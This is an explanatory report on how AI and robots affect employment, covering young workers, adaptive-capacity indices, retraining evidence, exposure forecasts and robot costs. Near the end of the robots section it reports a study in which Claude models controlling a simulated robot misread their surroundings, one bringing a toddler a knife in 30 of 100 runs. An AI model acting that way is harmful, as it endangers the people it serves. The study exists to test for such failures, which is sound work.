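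Hiring has slowed across the economy. In *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed the largest share of young people's difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to the general fall in job openings. They attributed a smaller but meaningful role to demand for AI-related jobs, especially for new graduates. A hiring slowdown hurts people without a job far more than people who have one, so it would hit the young first even if AI had no effect. But the slowdown does not explain why the young lost more ground in exposed occupations than in others.

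### Pay

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure, but their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Average weekly pay across the United States rose 7.5% between autumn 2022 and early 2026, compared with 8.5% in the most exposed industries and 16.7% in computer systems design, according to Dallas Fed figures in the Dallas Express.

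Average pay in exposed work can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an office employs ten juniors at $20 an hour and ten experienced staff at $40, for an average of $30. If four juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to $32.50. A similar change in the mix of workers seems to explain the pay increase in the Current Population Survey. Average hourly earnings rose about 2% per standard deviation of exposure, but the increase disappeared when Dominski and colleagues compared workers with similar characteristics.

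### Why exposure and losses diverge

Two recent economic models help explain why a highly exposed job can keep its workers while a less exposed one loses them. *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson's paper on pay, also predicts which workers lose out, depending on which tasks a machine takes over. Experienced workers can do both the hard and easy parts of a job, while beginners can do only the easy parts.

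Suppose the staff of an insurance office spend half their time on standard letters, which anyone can write after a week's training, and half on disputed claims, which take years to learn to handle. If software writes the letters, exposure is 50% and the firm no longer needs beginners. Fewer people qualify for the remaining work, so employment falls and pay tends to rise. If software settles the disputed claims instead, exposure is still 50%, but almost anyone can do the remaining work, so pay falls and the firm may hire more people.

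The losses since 2022 look more like the first case, because employment has fallen for beginners and risen for mid-career graduates. But under the model, pay for comparable workers should also have risen, and it hasn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the two effects may be cancelling each other out, or that firms are slow to change salaries.

Brynjolfsson offers a related explanation in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He says that language models learn from knowledge that people have written down, which is also what new graduates bring from university, while experienced workers rely on knowledge they picked up on the job. If so, young graduates should have suffered heavy employment losses, but the evidence for this is weak. In the payroll data, the link between written-down knowledge and slow employment growth among young workers disappeared after the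 researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. The Current Population Survey suggests larger losses among young people without a bachelor's degree.

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2025) concerns how many of a job's tasks a machine can take. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the idea is that one bad component can ruin the whole product. In such a job, the value of the output depends on multiplying the quality of each task, not adding it:

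output = q₁ × q₂ × q₃

Suppose a worker has 12 hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Software can do any of them at a quality of 4, the same quality the worker achieves by dividing the time equally.

| Tasks the software does | Hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 |
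| 3 | none | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |

The worker is worth more at an exposure of two thirds than at one third, because the worker spends the freed hours on tasks that software can't do. The firm has an alternative to employing anyone only when software can do the last task, and even then the worker triples the output. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic infer that, in jobs like this, employment effects may appear only once AI covers every task.

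This could explain why customer service lost young workers while software development, which is more exposed, contributed so little to the decline. A developer who spends less time typing code can spend more time deciding what to build or checking that it works, and a better program is worth more. Most callers who want to reset a password gain nothing from a longer conversation, so when agents save time on calls, the call centre needs fewer of them. The difference depends less on education than on whether extra time improves the result, but jobs that require a degree probably have more tasks where it does.

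The explanation doesn't fit all the evidence on programmers, because the payroll records show falling employment among the youngest software developers. These developers may spend most of their time on the kind of code that AI now writes and have little say over what to build. If so, a single exposure score for an occupation can't show which of its workers are at risk, because their jobs differ.

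## Which groups can adjust to losing a job

People can fare very differently after losing a job. An analyst who lives in a large city and has a year's savings has time to look for similar work, while a 58-year-old secretary in a small town may have to take the first offer. Exposure scores don't account for savings or location, so the most exposed group may not be the worst hurt, even where exposure does lead to job loss. In the United States, the workers most exposed to language models are on average better able to recover than other workers. The main exception is clerical staff, most of whom are women.

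### How the adaptive capacity index works

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, used a four-component index to score adaptive capacity in 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the American workforce. Adaptive capacity is how well a worker could recover from losing a job.

Savings are the median wealth of an occupation's workers, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts. Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score. The measure of local labour markets is the density of jobs of all kinds in the areas where the occupation's workers are. Skill transferability compares an occupation's skills and activities, as O*NET rates them, with those of every other occupation, and gives more weight to occupations that are large or that official projections expect to grow:

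transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) / Σ (jobs × (1 + growth))

Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale, reversed the sign for age, took a simple average and ranked the results. For example, an occupation that is 1.0 standard deviations above average on savings, 0.5 on transferability, 0.6 on density and 0.3 on its share of older workers has an average of (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.45. If that is higher than the averages for the occupations of 70% of workers, the score is 0.70.

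The adaptive capacity index has a correlation of 0.50 with the exposure scores (beta) of Eloundou and colleagues. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, these figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million.

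Savings contribute most to exposed workers' advantage. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings, 0.43 with density and only 0.23 with transferable skills. In research that Manning and Aguirre review, Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30% of the lost income, partly by drawing on liquid savings. But severance pay worth two months' earnings, which let people search for longer, did not lead to noticeably better pay. The index is therefore good evidence that most exposed workers could get through some months without a salary, but weaker evidence that they would get their old salary back.

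CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* reports that roughly 70% of exposed workers could probably move to a job with comparable earnings. The 70% seems to be the share of exposed workers with above-median capacity to adjust (26.5 / 37.1). The index doesn't estimate earnings after a job loss, so this calculation doesn't show that their new jobs would pay about the same.

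### Clerical workers

The table shows some occupations in the most exposed quarter. Capacity is a percentile, so a capacity of 14 means that the occupation scores above those of 14% of workers.

| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
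| Receptionists | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

Secretaries and marketing managers have almost the same exposure but are near opposite ends of the scale of capacity to adjust. The 6.1 million vulnerable workers are in ten occupations, and the top three rows of the table account for 5 million of them. The rest include payroll clerks, court clerks and insurance sales agents. Raising the cut-off from 25 to 30 would add about 1.3 million people to the total, most of them receptionists.

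Women make up 86% of these 6.1 million workers, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for Brookings by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026). Mark Muro, a co-author, told CBS News that this was "more about what women do in the economy rather than what they are". Anthropic's usage records also showed more women than men in the most exposed jobs, but workers in those jobs earned more than average, while the 6.1 million have little saved. The groups differ because a profile of all exposed workers includes marketing managers as well as secretaries.

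An occupation's score can also misrepresent individual workers. Some secretaries have paid off their homes and have well-paid partners, while some analysts are in debt. Manning and Aguirre note that data on individuals would show more precisely who is vulnerable.

### Women without degrees

Actual employment has also begun to differ by sex. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Nicole Smith, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, compared employment in 2017–2019 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 by how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. Carpenters score 0.80, bank tellers 1.64 and accountants 3.09, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

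In Pew's model, men's employment fell by 4.9% in the least exposed occupation and grew by 17.8% in the most exposed. Women's employment hardly changed in the least exposed occupation and grew by 0.5% in the most exposed. Exposed work therefore grew, but nearly all of the growth went to men. The change in employment for each extra point of exposure shows that this gap comes from people without a bachelor's degree.

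| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate's degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Neither figure for graduates is statistically significant. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, points out that few men without degrees benefit from the growth in exposed jobs, because most work in jobs such as truck driving and construction. Women without degrees are more often secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives.

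Pew doesn't claim that AI caused the difference, and there are good reasons for caution. The comparison leaves out 2020 to 2022 but still includes the lasting effects of the pandemic, so some of the change came before ChatGPT. Pew also counted people rather than jobs, so if graduates replace retiring secretaries, the count of women without degrees falls even though the jobs survive. Pew used the same household survey in which Dominski and colleagues had found losses among young people without degrees, so the two results are not independent.

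Payroll records, however, suggest that AI is not behind the gap between men's and women's employment growth. Fortune (2026) reports that in ADP data on 4.6 million workers, the gap was about the same in exposed jobs as in unexposed ones, whereas it should widen with exposure if AI were the cause. Pew found no gap among graduates, so a comparison of all young workers could still miss a problem confined to women without degrees. For now, the evidence that women in clerical jobs would struggle to recover from losing them is stronger than the evidence that they have already lost jobs to AI.

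### What a lost job costs

Much of what economists know about job loss comes from factory closures and mass layoffs, after which workers' earnings can stay lower for more than a decade. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributes most of the loss to lower pay in the next job, which unemployment insurance doesn't cover, rather than to time out of work. More than a third of Americans who lost a job they had held for at least three years were not back in work in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*.

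Older workers find it much harder to adjust to losing a job. Manning and Aguirre review one study which found that Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44, and another which found that older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger ones. After mass layoffs, workers aged 51 to 65 were still less likely to be employed four years later, while those under 50 had almost fully recovered.

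Findings conflict on whether better-educated workers lose more when they are displaced. Braga (2018) found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, while high school dropouts lost 3%, because the college graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. Athey and co-authors (2024) found smaller losses among better-educated workers in Sweden.

Even if Braga is right, the graduate isn't necessarily worse off. Someone who earned $80,000 and loses 20% still has $64,000, while someone who earned $30,000 and loses 3% has $29,100. The graduate has lost far more money but is much less likely to fall behind on the rent. So whether exposed graduates would be "hurt more" than the factory workers before them depends on whether "hurt" means lost income or hardship.

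How well people's earnings recover also depends on the kind of job they move into. Neffke and co-authors (2024) found that displaced workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. This could be bad news for exposed professionals, who have fewer demanding jobs to move up to than machine operators do. It is also the best argument for treating factory workers' losses as an imperfect guide to professionals' losses.

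Today's exposed workers have the advantage of being spread across many places. A large plant's closure can eliminate a big share of a town's jobs, but no town depends that heavily on clerical work. Across 927 American metropolitan and smaller urban areas, the share of workers in highly exposed, low-capacity occupations ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and in 90% of the areas it is between 3.1% and 5.2%. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and governments employ many administrators. However, politicians can more easily overlook job losses that are scattered.

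### People who never got the job

The adaptive capacity index describes people who already have an occupation, so it leaves out new entrants, who have no seniority or specialised experience to lose. The index also treats a young workforce as an advantage, and the evidence on young people who lose jobs partly supports this. Kletzer and Fairlie (2003), whom Manning and Aguirre cite, found that young displaced men earned 18.3% less at first but only 9.1% less after five years.

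For young people, failing to get a first job is a larger danger than losing one. Firms have reduced their hiring of young people in exposed work more than they have dismissed them, and research finds that graduating in a recession can lower pay for years. Small losses add up over a career. If pay would otherwise stay constant, a 22-year-old who earns 5% less for 40 years loses two years' pay, slightly more than the 1.8 years' pay that a 55-year-old loses by earning 18% less for 10 years.

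Rachel Lipson, a former senior policy adviser on the CHIPS semiconductor programme under the Biden administration, argues for a separate policy for early careers. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, reports Lipson's evidence that less advantaged graduates have larger long-term wage losses. Lipson identifies four possible causes of weak hiring: young people lack the right skills, can't find employers who want them, face too few entry-level jobs, or cost more than they produce at first. Apprenticeships would help with skills, but training does little if the jobs aren't there.

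Some beginners' work may be disappearing at companies that use AI heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and its hiring managers valued autonomy and judgment more than before, relative to technical expertise and implementation. People usually acquire judgment by doing implementation work first. An AI company is an extreme case, and a smaller share of a growing workforce may still mean more junior staff.

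### What retraining achieves

Retraining is often proposed for workers who lose their jobs to AI. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic examined 56 randomised American trials of retraining programmes in a review that Anthropic published in August 2026. Offering someone a place cost about $13,000, and it raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Programmes roughly broke even once the reviewers counted extra taxes and lower benefit payments.

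If all 6.1 million vulnerable workers lost their jobs and each got a place in an average training programme, the training would cost about $79 billion and raise the number in work by 120,000 to 180,000. These are only rough estimates, because most past trainees were not clerks. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers in large numbers.

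Sector programmes, which work with employers in a growing industry to train people and place them directly into jobs, achieved gains several times larger, but attempts to copy them have often failed. The leading programmes accept about one applicant in five, according to a machine-written summary of the review, The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026). Their results may therefore be a poor guide to how training would help a secretary in her late fifties whom they would have turned away.

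Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, followed trainees through American tax records from 1999 to 2025 and checked their estimates against 37 randomised trials. Gains from training varied widely between places and years, even within one programme, and were largest where more trainees got jobs in the industry they had trained for. Those gains lasted after people left their first job, so trainees seem to learn something on the job that the course doesn't teach.

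The main US federal retraining programme seldom moves people into work less exposed to automation. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analysed more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 and found that many participants returned to their old field. Results depended on age, previous occupation and the local labour market. However, the researchers measured exposure by how routine the new job was, which suits earlier computers better than language models. By that measure, a payroll clerk who retrained to write marketing copy would count as a success, even though language models can also write marketing copy.

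In a study by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, trainees' earnings gains came mostly in the most recent years, when employers were shortest of staff. Displaced workers gained from training but gained less if they aimed for an occupation highly exposed to AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), which spoke with Karen Ni, one of the researchers.

### If many professions shrink together

The evidence behind the index comes mostly from times when some people lost jobs while most employers kept hiring. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their estimates may not hold if AI changes the whole economy. The transferability formula shows why. Suppose an analyst could move into consulting, project management or care work, with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and 100 jobs in each.

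| Jobs in consulting, project management, care | Analyst's transferability |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.70 |
| 50, 50, 100 | 0.60 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.70 |

If AI halves employment in the two office occupations, the analyst's score drops to that of someone with a similarity of 0.6 to every occupation, and the advantage of a transferable skill set is gone. If employment in all three occupations halves, the score returns to 0.70 although half the jobs have disappeared, because the formula divides by total employment. The final index only ranks workers against each other, so half of them would be above the median even in a depression, and it doesn't measure whether any of them are well placed to adjust.

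Savings would protect workers better for a while, since they cover living costs whatever happens to the profession, but they are most useful to people waiting for a suitable vacancy. The Great Recession provides a partial test because many industries cut jobs at once. Afterward, the real earnings of workers with below-median wealth fell by 10%, while wealthier workers lost less. However, that recession did not specifically target lawyers, analysts and programmers, and displaced workers' losses were larger in regions where employment was growing slowly.

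The objection therefore seems right about how much everyone could lose, but less convincing about who would lose most. Graduates would face more competition for the jobs they usually move into, but they would enter the slump with more money than clerks. Clerks would also face more competition, and if many of them moved into childcare, as Manning and Aguirre suggest they might, pay there could fall even though AI can do little of the work.

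## Forecasting which occupations come next

Economists have had little success predicting which occupations will still be hiring a decade later, and the newest forecasts conflict. Some scenarios for language models put educated workers at a disadvantage, while new measures of what robots can do put less educated workers at risk, as older robot studies did. Which group loses more will depend largely on how quickly robots become cheaper than people, and forecasters disagree widely about that.

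### Offshorable jobs and official projections

In 2007 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs could move abroad within a decade or two, though he did not estimate how many actually would. He ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily someone in another country could do the work and deliver it from there. Computer programmers and data entry keyers were near the top, and the ranking had little or no correlation with education or pay. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic report that a decade later, employment in most of the jobs he identified as vulnerable was still growing at a healthy rate.

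Blinder's test resembled Frey and Osborne's later rule of thumb for generative AI, that software can potentially automate any work people can do remotely. Blinder may well have been right about which jobs could move abroad, but his score left out the difficulty of managing distant staff and any growth in demand for the work, both of which probably kept jobs at home.

Massenkoff and McCrory also note that the US government's projections of occupational growth have usually got the direction right but have predicted little beyond what extending past trends would show. This weakens one argument for observed exposure, that official growth projections are lower for the occupations it ranks highest. The agreement may only mean that people use Claude a lot in occupations that were already growing slowly.

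The government's method makes this result likely. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the agency assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for new technologies conservatively, where it sees convincing evidence. It argues that this assumption has generally held up because employers take time to integrate new tools, but concedes that AI could speed up progress. A method like this would be late to reflect a turning point such as the reversal of the education gradient.

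The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that total employment will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, or 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. Occupations highly exposed to AI can still grow in these projections. TechInformed reports that the agency expects computing and mathematical jobs to grow by 7% and data scientists by 35%, partly because companies need people to build AI systems. The agency also expects computers to handle more of customer service representatives' calls.

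Early figures fit the pessimistic half of that forecast. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 occupations that the agency had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. These occupations account for about 10 million jobs, so they lost about 20,000 jobs, whereas growth at the overall rate would have added about 80,000. The largest losses were among customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople. The group also includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so employment in the other 17 occupations combined fell by more than 0.2%. However, the number of secretaries was falling long before ChatGPT, and the earlier trend would have predicted part of the decline.

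### The government's exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing an AI exposure category for each occupation alongside its projections. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) describes the method. The agency uses five existing sources. Some rate what AI could do, and others record how people use it. The agency converts the scores to percentile ranks and sorts occupations into four groups.

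Combining several sources is sensible, because the ratings agree much better on the order of occupations than on the level of exposure. But ranks can miss changes in that level. If four occupations have exposures of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and a better model doubles all of them, their ranks stay the same even though the most exposed one goes from 40% to 80%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that an exposure category does not predict adoption, productivity or worker replacement, or distinguish automation from augmentation. The theoretical sources are also based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, before reasoning models and agents. Most of the five sources cover only language, and all of them treat a job as a list of independent tasks, so they can't account for a bottleneck that keeps a person in the job.

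A low exposure category is therefore a poor guide to whether a job is safe from automation. A language-based ranking would probably put taxi drivers near the bottom because their work involves little text, but driverless taxis already carry passengers. An adviser who used these categories to steer a payroll clerk towards driving could be moving the clerk from one exposed job to another.

### A scenario in which educated work loses ground

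Liu and colleagues, who traced patents and occupations back to 1850, also used their model to make forecasts. They assume that AI will automate cognitive tasks that require little prior experience, much as twentieth-century machines took over manual tasks.

The model turns this assumption into demand for labour by treating AI as a fall in the price of software for particular tasks. Each task combines labour and equipment:

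task output = [g × labour^((ν − 1)/ν) + (1 − g) × equipment^((ν − 1)/ν)]^(ν/(ν − 1))

Here g is the importance of labour in the task, and ν (nu) measures how easily firms can replace labour with equipment. If the price of the equipment halves, a firm that minimises its costs multiplies the ratio of equipment to labour by 2^ν. The ratio quadruples if ν is 2 and rises by about 40% if ν is 0.5. Liu and colleagues assume that firms can replace labour within a task more easily than they can replace one task with another, so cheaper equipment usually saves labour.

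Tasks combine into occupations, and occupations into industries. When software gets cheaper, the effect on demand for an occupation depends on the occupation's mean exposure and how concentrated that exposure is. Cheaper software also raises productivity, which lets the industry expand and helps occupations that aren't exposed to the software.

Their historical estimates give a rough idea of the scale: about 12 points less employment growth over ten years for each standard deviation of mean exposure, and about 6.5 points more for each one of concentration. Suppose an office occupation is one standard deviation above average on both measures and a building trade is one below on both. The office job would grow 5.5 points less than average and the trade 5.5 points more, so the gap would be 11 points over ten years. That is a little over one point a year, about as much as technology used to favour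 the most educated occupations. (This is only an illustration, because the actual scenario uses a calibrated model.)

Liu and colleagues predict that AI will shift relative demand towards occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often men. Technology pushed employment the other way during the twentieth century, and they expect AI to reverse those trends only partially. Between 1980 and 2020, the most educated fifth of occupations outgrew the least educated fifth by 2.0 points a year, and technology accounted for only 0.9 of those points. If technology's contribution became −0.9 and nothing else changed, the most educated fifth would still grow 0.2 points a year faster.

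The prediction depends heavily on the assumption about experience. If AI takes only the tasks that beginners can do, experienced lawyers and engineers keep most of their work. If it also takes the tasks that need experience, mean exposure rises in the best-paid jobs, and the concentration of exposure protects workers less because they have fewer tasks to move to. The shift away from educated work would then be larger than in the scenario.

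William Kerr objects in the published comment that some of the biggest threats to a job don't appear in its task list. This problem is more serious for a forecast than for a history, because a historian can look up what happened to the coal miners.

Outcomes since 2022 only partly fit the scenario. Young people have lost ground in exposed jobs, which is consistent with the assumption about experience. But Dominski and colleagues found the clearest losses among young people without degrees and gains among mid-career graduates, so the predicted shift away from educated workers has not yet appeared.

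The evidence by sex also supports the scenario less than it seems to. Adkins reports the overall result of Nicole Smith's Pew analysis, in which employment grew by 6.3% among men and 0.2% among women for each extra point of exposure. The scenario also predicts that men will do better, but because exposed occupations, where many women work, will shrink. In Pew's data, men gained jobs within the exposed occupations.

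When the prediction applies may depend on how fast the economy grows. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range as long as AI no more than doubles the normal growth rate, and wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry. Knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than ever before. Society as a whole is far richer in those scenarios, so knowledge workers' losses would mainly be a problem of how to share the gains.

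### What robots can do and what they cost

Neither scenario covers robots, which could change the forecast for all manual workers. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, rates whether robots available today can do each physical task in O*NET. The study defines a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, so it includes driverless cars as well as factory arms.

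By this measure, robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks. The most exposed workers are more often men and have less education and lower pay, so the gradient is negative, as in the older robot studies. Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed, but nurses and general repair workers are not, because current robots can do little of their work even under tightly controlled conditions.

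Robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, so "three quarters" sounds more alarming than it should. In *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* ("Robots can do 74% of physical work, but only 0.3% costs less than people"), the Korean reporter 최 (2026) explains that some tasks are feasible only in places designed for robots, such as assembly lines, while others are also feasible in orderly places such as warehouses, and some even in unpredictable places such as roads.

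Cost reduces the figure far more.

| | Share of all working time |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 46% |
| Physical tasks that robots can do in some setting | 34% |
| Tasks that robots can do as cheaply as people | 0.3% |

Robots are competitive in less than 1% of the work they can technically do. For example, a robot with a camera and AI can weld, but a welder's job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality. According to 최, automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is different because robots can do 97% of the work.

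Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that if robot prices keep falling at their historical rate of about 3% a year, the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. At that rate, robots would become 20% cheaper in about seven years, which would raise the competitive share only to 0.8%.

The study also finds that over the past 50 years, pay and employment declined more in jobs more exposed to robots. This is some evidence that the index identifies the right jobs, although factory workers also faced competition from imports in those decades. Each year robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't yet do. If that pace continued, the share of physical work that robots can't do would fall from 26% to about 21% in a decade, so on past trends both capability and cost would change slowly.

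### An index of what robots might do

Sartor and colleagues measure how closely each job matches the abilities that robot developers are trying to build. Their index is an upper bound because it does not account for cost, safety rules or whether today's hardware works.

They used a language model to condense 78 academic, industry and standards documents into 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. Another model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 to 4. It rated every pair 20 times, in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer or a safety inspector. The researchers divided the average by 4 and added up the results for each ability:

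relatedness of an ability = Σ over capabilities (average rating / 4)

An occupation's score is the average of these totals, weighted by importance and level as in the index for language models.

Across 774 occupations, the correlation between the score and required education is −0.71. The average score falls from 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in the occupations that require the least education to 1.22 below it in those that require the most. The score's correlation is −0.42 with pay and −0.55 with the share of women. Pile-driver operators and sewing machine operators score highest, and most of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are university teaching jobs.

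There are exceptions in both directions. Airline pilots, who often have degrees, are in the top 20, while telemarketers, who seldom need one, are third from the bottom. The index ranks sewing machine operators second, although robots handle cloth so poorly that a Chinese factory pays people to film themselves sewing. A high score means the job uses abilities robot developers are working on, which could be true for decades before a robot can do the job.

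The table shows standardised scores for some of the 22 job families used to calculate the rank correlation of −0.93 with exposure to language models. A score of 0 is the average occupation.

| Job family | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving materials | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computing and mathematics | −1.11 | 1.45 |
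| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |

Part of this mirror image comes from the method. Both indices average over the same abilities with the same weights, so a job that depends more on physical abilities necessarily depends less on the others. If jobs differed only in their mix of physical and cognitive abilities, the two indices would rank them in exactly opposite order. A correlation close to −1 is therefore unsurprising.

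The middle and bottom of the table are more useful for forecasting. Healthcare support and personal care jobs, many of which don't require a degree, score at or below average on both indices. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff reach a similar result by looking at tasks. They find that about 80% of working time is exposed to either robots or language models, and that the rest is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack.

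Job losses from AI software would also fall in different places than those from robots. In the United States, 18% of workers are in industries highly exposed to robots and 43% are in industries highly exposed to AI software. The share highly exposed to robots is 24% in Kentucky and 7% in the District of Columbia. In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low exposure to robots, but 58% are in industries with high exposure to AI software. Neither a single national forecast nor a retraining programme with the same courses in every state would account for these differences.

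### Whether robots will keep getting cheaper slowly

The 40-year estimate depends almost entirely on the 3% annual fall in prices. At that rate, a robot costs about 30% of today's price after 40 years (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). The table shows how long it takes to reach that price at other rates, if nothing else changes.

| Annual fall in price | Years to reach 30% of today's price |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 6% | 20 |
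| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 5 to 6 |

Robot prices could fall faster than past prices suggest, because those prices are for machines that specialists had to program for each job. Sartor and colleagues note that robots that run on general, trained models could cut installation, programming and maintenance costs. If the same robot can pack boxes one week and load shelves the next, a small firm doesn't need an engineer for every change, and the price per task could fall much faster than the price of the machine.

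Recent results make this more plausible. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, note that models trained specifically for robots can now cope with unfamiliar places and transfer skills from one robot to another. General-purpose models are also surprisingly good at controlling robots. In the past year, Google's Argon taught a humanoid robot to play the beanbag game cornhole, and OpenAI's Astra handled objects better than the best models built specifically for that task. Since millions of people already use models like these for office work, improvements that office customers pay for could also benefit robots.

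Past predictions about household robots are one reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected examples going back decades. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for these robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected one in every Korean home by 2020.

Their experiments also suggest that robots will be able to do a task some time before employers trust them to do it. They gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence about real homes, but a care home or a hospital would want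 it close to zero.

Forty years is probably too long for tasks such as driving and packing, where robots already work outside purpose-built cells or can do almost the whole job. It may be a reasonable guess for nursing, where robots can't yet do the work at any price. A single date for robots hides differences of decades between physical occupations.

### Jobs that software could learn by practice

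Language models could also reach more of the workforce without any robots. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built a reinforcement-learning index to try to predict which occupations would be affected, based on which tasks a model could learn by practice. They argue that reinforcement learning now drives most progress at the leading AI companies. If so, ratings of what models can do today would miss jobs whose tasks are easy for a model to practise but involve little text.

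A language model scores each task from 1 to 10 on eight properties:

- how clearly somebody can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- whether the model can see the information it needs
- how little the task varies from one case to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and precisely feedback arrives
- whether the work runs through tools that a program can operate
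- whether it leaves something that a grader can inspect

Tasks that need a body get zero. For the rest, with S for the average of the eight scores:

task score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

A hypothetical control-room task, adjusting output to match demand, might score 9, 8, 8, 6, 6, 8, 9 and 9. The average is 7.875, which converts to a task score of 76. The operator's only other task in this example is inspecting pumps on foot, which scores zero. If the two tasks have importance ratings of 4.5 and 3.5 respectively, the occupation scores (4.5 × 76 + 3.5 × 0) / 8 = 43, compared with 29 for the average occupation.

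The largest group this index adds to the exposed list is monitoring and control jobs, all of which have low beta scores. They include air traffic controllers, power dispatchers, nuclear reactor operators, gas plant operators, railway conductors and yardmasters, and supervisors of aircraft cargo handling. These jobs suit model training because they have instrument records, and because the worker chooses from a limited set of actions and soon sees the result.

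The index also adds mental health and addiction counsellors to the list, but they score only 5 to 7 points above the median, so small changes in the ratings could remove them. Railway conductors and power plant operators stay on the list whichever of the four scores by Eloundou and colleagues serves as the comparison.

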